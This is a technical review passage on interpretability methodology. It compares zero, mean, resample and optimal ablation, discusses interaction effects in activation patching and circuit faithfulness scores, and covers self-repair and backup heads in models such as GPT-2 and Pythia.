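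Testing connections one at a time can also miss routes that work together. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) identified four later heads that responded to an important head, Head 3. To measure how much of Head 3's effect these four carried jointly, the study removed Head 3 while holding them at their normal outputs. This would have prevented all the damage if they carried the whole effect, but it prevented only 3.0% of it in the part of the data with the most dust. Holding four control heads fixed instead increased the damage by 4.1%. Most of Head 3's effect must therefore have taken other routes, such as the MLPs, many heads with small contributions, or a direct path to the output.

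### Interactions hidden in single ablations

Even a correctly measured total effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching mixes a component's own contribution with its interactions with everything else in the model.

There are two ways to patch a head. One can run the clean prompt and replace the head's output with its value from a corrupted prompt, which removes information. Or one can run the corrupted prompt and insert the head's clean output, which restores information. Let $M$ be the head's output and $B$ everything that goes around it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. With primes for the corrupted values, the two effects are

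$$\text{removal} = Y(M, B) - Y(M', B), \qquad \text{restoration} = Y(M, B') - Y(M', B').$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the removal effect the natural indirect effect and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect. The interaction is the removal effect minus the restoration effect. Suppose the output is the product $MB$, where $M = 2$ and $B = 3$ in the clean run and both are 1 in the corrupted run. Corrupting only $M$ in the clean run lowers the output from 6 to 3, and restoring only $M$ in the corrupted run raises it from 1 to 2. The removal effect is 3, the restoration effect is 1, and the interaction is 2.

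The interaction disappears if the rest of the model responds linearly, or if the head or its surroundings are the same on both prompts. Its largest possible size is proportional to the change in $M$, the change in $B$ and the curvature of the function that turns them into an output. Similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions, and removal and restoration then rank the heads in almost the same order:

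| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Range of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A ranking can show high agreement and still be incomplete. With swapped names, none of the IOI circuit's four induction heads appears in the top 26 of the removal ranking, but with three unrelated names, one of them ranks second. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so it tests the heads that detect repetition less directly.

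Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the IOI heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted version. Restoring the name mover L9H9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing it from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the 12th-largest drop, because an interaction of −2.281 offset most of the effect measured by restoring it. Ranking heads by single ablations would therefore greatly understate the effect L9H9 can have alone.

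Restoration misses different heads than removal does. The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one ranks that high by restoration. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so the information these heads supply is useful only when the rest of the circuit is working on the clean prompt.

### From single heads to groups

Interactions also arise between ablated components. For two heads, A and B, the effect of ablating both is

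$$\text{effect of A} + \text{effect of B} + \text{cross-interaction}.$$

If the cross-interaction is negative, each head matters less once the other is gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative cross-interaction for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name, which makes sense because the S-inhibition heads rely on information from those nine. A positive cross-interaction can reveal a backup head. Removing L10H2 alone lowered the logit difference by only 0.05, but removing it after the name movers lowered the difference by 0.31.

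The same problem affects large groups of heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. No one could have predicted this reversal from any score for those heads in the intact model.

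Ranking heads by single ablations therefore measures only how much the model would lose if it lost one head and nothing else. The ten heads with the largest individual effects may not be the ten that matter most together. Running the patches in both directions checks for such interactions and adds only one run per head and prompt. A large interaction is a reason to test the head in combination with others. Results on artificial test models may give false reassurance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers built to run known programs, which researchers use to evaluate circuit-finding methods.

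*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model that patching and zero ablation can disagree even when the components' contributions simply add up. Suppose a model answers "yes" if the sum of two components is positive, and each contributes −0.5 on one prompt. Removing either one leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no" and neither component is necessary for it. But if each contributes +1 on another prompt, patching in either of those values raises the sum to +0.5, which is sufficient to change the answer to "yes".

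Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 runs per prompt, and larger groups quickly become impractical. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) reduces the number of runs by first selecting pairs with methods that take less compute. For each selected pair, it restores component $u$ alone, then $u$ and $v$ together, and treats a large additional gain as a sign that $v$ passes on part of $u$'s effect. But if $v$ only passes on what it receives from $u$, restoring $u$ already restores $v$, and the additional gain is zero. If the two contribute independently, the gain is $v$'s own effect. Testing whether they interact also requires restoring $v$ alone and subtracting its effect from the gain.

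## Replacement values and circuit faithfulness scores

An ablation has to put some value in place of the activation it removes. That value affects how important a single head appears and how faithful a whole circuit appears. The options are easiest to compare if one writes a head's output on input $x$ as an average plus a deviation:

$$z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's mean output over a set of reference inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is whatever sets this input apart from that mean.

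| Method | Replacement | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ |
| Resample ablation | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | $\delta(x)$, with another input's deviation in its place |

Suppose a head writes two numbers at the end of an IOI sentence. The first is always 5 and raises the logits of all names. The second is +2 when the answer is "Mary" and −2 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. On a "Mary" prompt the head writes (5, 2). Zero ablation changes this to (0, 0), mean ablation to (5, 0), and resampling from a "John" prompt to (5, −2). Zero ablation therefore makes every name less likely and removes the preference for "Mary", mean ablation removes only the preference, and resampling replaces it with a preference for "John". Losing the 5 lowers the probability of "Mary" but doesn't change the logit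 difference between the two names, because the 5 raises both logits equally.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes between deleting information and "spoofing", which means inserting misleading information. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally likely labels and relies entirely on one component. If an ablation only deletes the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the ablation instead inserts the activation from an input with the other label, a fully confident classifier gives the right label a probability of zero and the loss is infinite, even though the component is equally important in both cases.

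Miller and colleagues saw the same contrast in Pythia-2.8B, on prompts about whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the same as random guessing. Resampling the whole model brought it to 0%, because the donor prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport. A circuit that other researchers proposed for this task also scored 0% under resampling but far higher under mean ablation. Those researchers were only trying to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the low score does not refute them.

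### Choosing the reference inputs

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies among the reference inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so their means do not indicate that a name has occurred twice. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would preserve that information, because every such sentence repeats a name. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over the model's whole training distribution, which also removes whatever the prompts for one task have in common.

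The choice between one mean per position and one mean for all positions matters in the same way. Separate means preserve information that depends on position alone, which a single mean removes. But when prompts differ in length, only one may reach the last position. The mean there is then that prompt's own activation, so ablating that position removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

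They also don't zero a component at the start-of-text token. They regard its activation there as part of the architecture, because it is the same for every input and heads may attend to that token when no other token gives a strong signal. A hook that zeroes every position removes this activation too.

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score also depends on the number of reference inputs, rising steadily as the set grows. This is probably because a mean over a few inputs still contains traces of their particular names. With $n$ independent inputs, the mean's deviation from its expected value has $1/n$ of the variance of a single input's. With one input, mean ablation is the same as resampling. With seven, about the number of sentences per template that Wang and colleagues used, the typical deviation is still 38% as large as with one.

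### Is zero a neutral value?

Zero ablation needs no reference inputs, so two researchers who zero the same activation make the same intervention. It also removes everything the component writes, including any constant part, which is an advantage when the hypothesis covers that part. In the example above, the 5 is part of the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation would leave it in place. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want their IOI circuit to include that mechanism, and mean ablation to those who take it as given.

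The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero is arbitrary. Later layers are not normally trained to treat a zero as "no information". If a head always outputs 5, later layers may depend on that value, and replacing it with zero can put them in a state that never occurred in training. The model may then perform worse even if the head carries no useful information about the input. The effect of zeroing a head also depends on whether the software has moved the head's value bias elsewhere, as TransformerLens can.

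Zero is a natural replacement value in one setting, when the network was trained with dropout, which sets random parts of the model to zero. Li and Janson point out that if training regularly drops a component, later layers learn that zero means the component is missing. But dropout also encourages a model to spread the same computation over many components, so each one matters less and the model becomes harder to separate into parts.

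The mean is not always a neutral replacement either, because it can be a value the component never produces. A head that writes +2 and −2 equally often has a mean of 0, which it never writes. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to substitute when the rest of the model responds linearly and one measures squared error, but transformers are highly nonlinear. They add that almost any change to one internal activation produces a combination that cannot occur naturally, because the activations nearly determine one another. The fact that zero is off-distribution is therefore a weak reason to prefer the mean unless one also knows how later layers react to each value.

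### Optimal ablation

Instead of assuming that some value is neutral, Li and Janson search for the one that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal output and $M(x, a)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, they use

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

The loss $L$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move. Li and Janson use a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt. They start each constant at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

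The result cannot do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, so the search already considers them. Resampling from a random, unrelated prompt substitutes a different value each time, and its expected loss is the average of the losses for all those values. An average cannot be lower than the smallest possible loss. In practice gradient descent only approximates the best constant, but the differences are large. This table covers the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task:

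| Replacement | Mean loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Another IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired prompt: same sentence, random names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
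| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The last column compares each ranking of components with the one from paired prompts, which many circuit studies use. Zero ablation agrees with it least and optimal ablation most. A paired prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its activations introduce less misleading information into the rest of the model than those from an unrelated prompt would. For the same reason, they may leave useful information in place, so the paired-prompt ranking is not ground truth.

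Li and Janson go slightly too far in attributing all the damage beyond the optimal constant's to spoofing. They reason that the optimal constant also contains no information about the individual prompt, but a constant tuned to keep the task working may bring in a mechanism that the model does not normally use for it. They acknowledge this but think a model would rarely keep spare mechanisms for a complex task, since they waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small has backup heads for the IOI task, so this is a real possibility here. Like the mean, the optimal constant can also keep supplying the 5 that makes the model output a name. Optimal ablation is best read as measuring how well the model could do without the component's information about the particular prompt.

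The choice of replacement value also affects results for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits of about 1,000 edges, using different replacement values for everything outside the circuit. Optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than values from paired prompts, 62% lower than mean values and 88% lower than values from unrelated prompts.

They also scored the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for the IOI and year-range tasks. With optimal constants, the best circuit of equal size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on the year-range task. With the other replacement values, even circuits smaller than the hand-made ones had losses 84 to 85% lower on IOI and 70 to 84% lower on the year-range task. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-made circuits are close to the best for their size and that spoofing raises their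 loss under the older methods. The results could also mean that tuned constants make up for parts a circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between good and mediocre circuits.

### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues had already shown that the replacement value is only one of several choices that move a circuit's score. They describe an ablation by six:

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit by Wang and colleagues |
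|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another input, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or those in the hypothesis | Those in the hypothesis |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set of parts | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

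The seven earlier studies in the comparison each used a different combination of methodological choices. What counts as a good result depends on whether one damages or restores activations, and on whether one intervenes on the circuit or on everything outside it. Damaging everything outside the circuit in a clean run should leave performance intact, while damaging the circuit itself should make performance collapse. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back. This last test can be easier to pass than the first, because a restored head also affects later components that the circuit does not connect it to. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes.

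For the IOI task, the faithfulness score compares the logit difference of the ablated model, $F$, with that of the full model, $M$:

$$100 \times \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the model, and a negative score means that it prefers the wrong name. Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%, and changed the test:

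| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every position instead of following the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Use sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

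A test that uses the circuit's own edges and positions fits the original hypothesis best, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, since a circuit that scores 130% is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 70%. The connections outside the circuit must, on balance, have been lowering the logit difference, and the circuit omits this effect.

The direction of these shifts varies between circuits. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit from a small attention-only model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The circuit scored low when limited to its stated token positions, which suggests that its heads also matter at other tokens. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling whole heads. They would have had less reason to trust it if they had resampled edges, and more if they had replaced edges with means.

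The faithfulness score depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the ratio. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Another method is to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The first method gives averages of 2.25 and 2, for a score of 89%. The second gives percentages of 75% and 200%, for a score of 137.5%. Per-prompt percentages can become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and some of Miller and colleagues' scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

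The order matters because the circuit works better on some prompts than on others. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, even with the method held fixed. An average near 100% can come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### A model with two correct circuits

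Miller and colleagues used models with known algorithms to test the idea that the right ablation method is the one that finds the true circuit. The models came from Tracr, a program that compiles short pieces of code into the weights of a small transformer.

Their example, X-Proportion, computes at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Only one attention head and one MLP contribute to the computation. The head also receives the model's input directly, but it uses only the position of each token from that connection.

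The choice of ablation determines whether this connection belongs in the circuit. The third token has the same position in every input, so resampling replaces its position code with an identical one and nothing changes. Zero ablation deletes the code, and the model fails. Mean ablation would act like resampling here if each position had its own mean, but a single mean for all positions would delete the differences between positions, as zero ablation does.

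Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare three automatic search methods. They counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, which is right for zero ablation, but their searches used or approximated resampling. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference circuit and made all three methods score edges, each one recovered the circuit perfectly. The apparent failures came partly from judging resampling-based searches against a circuit defined by zero ablation. The connection belongs in the circuit only if finding each token's position is part of the task.

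### Circuits tested with several methods

Most circuits in trained models can't be compared with a known correct answer, so researchers can only check whether a conclusion holds when they change the method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for a copying task in five Pythia models. In each model, they ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits in total. The circuits for rarer and more common words had different edges. This could mean that the models copy them by different mechanisms, or that the search picks somewhat arbitrarily among edges that do the same job.

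To find out, they started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those unique to one condition. They measured how much this raised accuracy on that condition and on the other four. If the added edges are specialized, they should help their own condition more. The table gives the difference between the two gains, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
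|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was small but statistically significant in every model under resampling. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the resampled activations, because the advantage nearly disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation.

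The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Under zero ablation, the three largest models answered at most 0.5% of the prompts correctly, which left almost no room for a difference in accuracy. In the 70M model, the added edges lowered accuracy. Only the 160M model allows a reasonable comparison, and in that model the advantage did disappear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage was larger than under resampling in the three largest models. A large difference can fail a significance test because it is variable, so failing the test is not evidence of no difference.

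Their broader conclusion is safer. In the 160M model, edges unique to one frequency range helped the other conditions 93% as much as their own under resampling, 96% under mean ablation and 99.8% under zero ablation, so any specialization there is slight. The case is less clear for the 1.4B model, where the figure was 97% under resampling but only 66% under mean ablation.

The choice between nodes and edges had a much larger effect. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. They compared this with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. Under resampling, the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B gave an accuracy of 97.4% at source level and 12.4% at edge level. Under zero ablation, the three largest models kept 35 to 90% accuracy at source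 level and almost none at edge level. ACDC had selected less than 10% of the edges in those models, so edge-level evaluation zeroed more than 90% of them.

Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the IOI circuit, where cutting edges gave a higher score than ablating nodes. The two scores use different metrics. A logit difference can exceed the full model's when a test cuts connections that were reducing it. Accuracy measures only whether the right token comes first, and all but the smallest of these models were already close to 100%. Edge-level tests are more specific, but they do not always give lower scores.

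Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much better agreement between zero and mean ablation. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they used gradient-based searches to build one circuit from heads and MLPs and another from individual MLP neurons. They then tested whether removing a circuit does more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, and whether it harms the circuit's own task more than removing the circuits for the other five tasks does.

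| Circuits from their main search method | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs: extra harm compared with random sets | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLPs: extra harm to own task | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Neurons: extra harm compared with random sets | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons: extra harm to own task | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

The comparison with random sets is expressed as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy, and the figures for a circuit's own task are in percentage points. Both methods lead to the same conclusions. Circuits of heads and MLPs matter, but removing a task's own circuit harms that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task. Across all circuit-task pairs, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and 0.86 for neurons.

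Individual figures were less stable. With a second search method, the extra harm from removing the neuron circuit of Llama-3.2-3B Instruct was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation. Li and Subramani did not repeat the tests with resampling, which could have given different results.

Two features of Li and Subramani's design probably explain the agreement. They removed the circuit, which is usually a small part of the model, whereas the edge-level tests on the Pythia models removed almost everything outside the circuit. They also compared two ablations that used the same replacement value, so any general damage from zeros affects both and partly cancels. A faithfulness score compares an ablated model with an intact one, so this damage does not cancel.

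### Mean ablation in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues used mean ablation to find circuits in transformers trained on Python code with most of the weights forced to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target when every other node was fixed at its mean over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

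Averaging over general code makes this test harder to pass than averaging over the task's own prompts. A mean over strings that are about to close would already contain the information that a quotation mark comes next, so the circuit would only have to select which one. A mean over all the training data contains much less of this information. It also keeps each node at a typical level, so the circuit does not have to make up for missing constants as it would under zero ablation. This choice suits a search for the parts that respond to the input, but the circuits may leave out constants that the model needs.

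The scores also depend on an adjustment made outside the circuit. Gao and colleagues found that the pruned models were often badly calibrated, so they fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. In the reverse test, removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance.

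Gao and colleagues' strongest evidence for one circuit comes from changing the model's input, which requires no replacement value. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and the circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If the unpruned model works this way, a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues gave it longer lists, and it made the predicted mistakes.

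## How the rest of the model reacts to an ablation

Even if a researcher replaces the right activation with a well-chosen value, every later layer computes from an altered residual stream. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the component's output with the resulting changes in later layers. Other heads may contribute more than before, and normalization rescales what remains. Some places in a network are also so sensitive that almost any disturbance there does damage, regardless of what information it removes.

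### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers while mapping the IOI circuit, other heads copied the name instead, and heads that normally lower the correct name's logit lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of this self-repair to normalization and part to a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the ablated head and do so less once it is gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism unlikely.

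Normalization affects how much an ablation changes the logit difference. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final residual vector by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 and the components' outputs add up to a logit difference of 40 before the division, so the model's logit difference is 4. One head supplies 10 of the 40. If removing it also lowers the standard deviation to 9, the new logit difference is 30 / 9 = 3.33. The ablation has removed a quarter of the logit difference before the division, but only a sixth of it after. If the head had instead been cancelling part of other components' outputs, removing it could raise the standard deviation, and the loss after the division would be more than a quarter.

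Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these reactions on IOI prompts. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the answer name and split the result into parts:

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalization}$$

The harm is the fall in the logit difference, and the deficit is the removed heads' direct contribution to that difference before the ablation. Release comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of whatever token the earlier layers favour and have less to suppress once the retrieval heads are removed. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and the last term is the effect of the changed final normalization.

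Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Backup accounted for 0.51 logits and release for 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. A third of the repair therefore came from release, in which heads do less than usual.

The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits. The ablation raised the logit difference by about 0.05 in the 410-million-parameter model and lowered it by about 0.38 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Comparing only these effects would suggest that the small model hardly uses its retrieval heads, although the removed heads had contributed equally in both models.

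### Finding the backup heads

A head that acts only when others fail is hard to find in an intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, illustrate this with an idealized backup. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are not, let $b$ be the activation of the backup, and let the output depend on

$$q + (1 - q)\,b .$$

While $q = 1$, changing $b$ does not affect the output and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, just as for an irrelevant head. A score based only on a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish $b$ from an irrelevant head, even though the output depends entirely on $b$ once $q = 0$.

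Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed. Write $\ell_0$ for the intact model's logits and $\ell_M$ for the logits after zeroing a set of heads $M$. For a set of main heads $S$ and a candidate $u$, the score is

$$\mathcal{E}(\ell_S - \ell_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(\ell_0 - \ell_{\{u\}}).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits. It is the variance of $v$ across the vocabulary, with each token $t$ weighted by its probability $p_t$ in the intact model, averaged over prompts:

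$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t (v_t - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1. The size of this change is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Shifting every logit by the same amount has size zero. A head scores 0.09 if it has this effect only after the ablation being studied, and zero if it has the same effect before and after, however important it is.

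Gong and colleagues tested the score on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Zeroing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, although these heads had been contributing 2.52 directly:

| Heads | Direct contribution before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

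The backups' contribution tripled, rising by 1.11, but the other 133 heads changed by slightly more in total (1.17). The backups therefore explain only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably comes from the heads that lower the correct name's logit, as Wang and colleagues had observed.

The next table shows how well different scores recover the eight backups from the 141 remaining heads. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

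| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Measuring heads only after the ablation is not enough, because the ranking then includes heads that were already important before it. A high AUC also doesn't make the top of the ranking reliable, since only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are known backups.

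Two checks make the result more convincing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in how far their removal shifts the output. Using these sets in place of the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the backups do not simply respond to any damage of that size. The second check was needed because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing name movers, which favours any method that does the same. With an alternative list of five dormant heads, chosen using only the intact model, the AUC was 0.983 for conditional co-ablation and 0.444 for single ablation.

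**The freezing test.** A head's contribution can grow after an ablation without being responsible for the repair. To test whether other heads were responsible, Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and held those heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not react. If the logit difference falls further than with zeroing alone, the heads' reactions had been supporting it.

Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, and freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four sets of prompts. The largest drop, 1.36, came from freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method, none of which was a known backup. A large drop therefore shows that the frozen heads' reactions matter, but it doesn't show that those heads take over the name movers'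 job.

A head's effect could also grow after an ablation because of normalization, since a smaller divisor amplifies what every head writes. Gong and colleagues recorded the divisor of every normalization in the intact run and reused it in the ablated runs. With the divisors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, while the other heads' effects shrank on average. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had been obscuring the difference between backups and other heads.

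The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the score agreed with the repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that compensate for an ablation are already at work in the intact model, where they respond in proportion to a signal. When an ablation weakens that signal, their response changes accordingly, and the change looks like repair. On this account, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that waits for a failure.

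A single ablation can't show whether a response is switch-like or proportional, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. Four instruction-tuned models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. If such a neuron had activation 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, they would set it to $3 + 2\lambda$, where the dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the original value, −1 for the counterpart's value and 0 for the midpoint. Zero ablation is a dose of −1.5 on this scale, so it pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement as well as removing the information that the statement is true.

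For each later component, they measured how much it supported the verdict at each dose and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the dosed neurons. A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight: it supports the verdict more as the signal weakens. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model).

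In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues found a separate result that fits this account. When they scaled down the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose at each step by 3.6 to 3.9% of its original value, whereas a switch would have produced a jump. However, this is an average over heads and prompts, and many switches with different thresholds could also average out to a straight line.

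Under both accounts, the effect of a single ablation understates what the removed component contributed. The accounts differ in what they imply about the intact model. If the compensating heads are counterweights, they already affect the model's output before the ablation, so a description of the normal circuit should include them.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This result is weak evidence about zero ablation because they swapped a neuron's value for its counterpart's. That swap need not shorten the residual vector, so the normalization divisor was less likely to change.

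### Damage from any disturbance of the same size

Ablations also harm performance simply by disturbing the residual stream. Removing a component at a sensitive point may do no more harm than adding noise there. To separate this disturbance from the loss of the component's function, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares each ablation with a scrambled copy of itself.

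Mean ablation replaces a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar x$, which is the same as adding $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the output. The size-matched null adds $\Delta$ with its channels shuffled. If $\Delta$ is (3, 0, −4), a shuffled version might be (−4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5 and are added at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Each block keeps the same shuffle for all images and positions, and Kousar and Zia averaged the results over ten shuffles. The content effect is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the shuffled one.

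They worked with image classifiers, not language models, and measured accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images. MambaVision mixes attention with Mamba blocks, while DeiT-Small and Swin-T use only attention. All figures are in percentage points except the last column:

| Model | Mean damage from removing one block | Largest extra damage from the real ablation | Content effect relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
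| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 0.91 |

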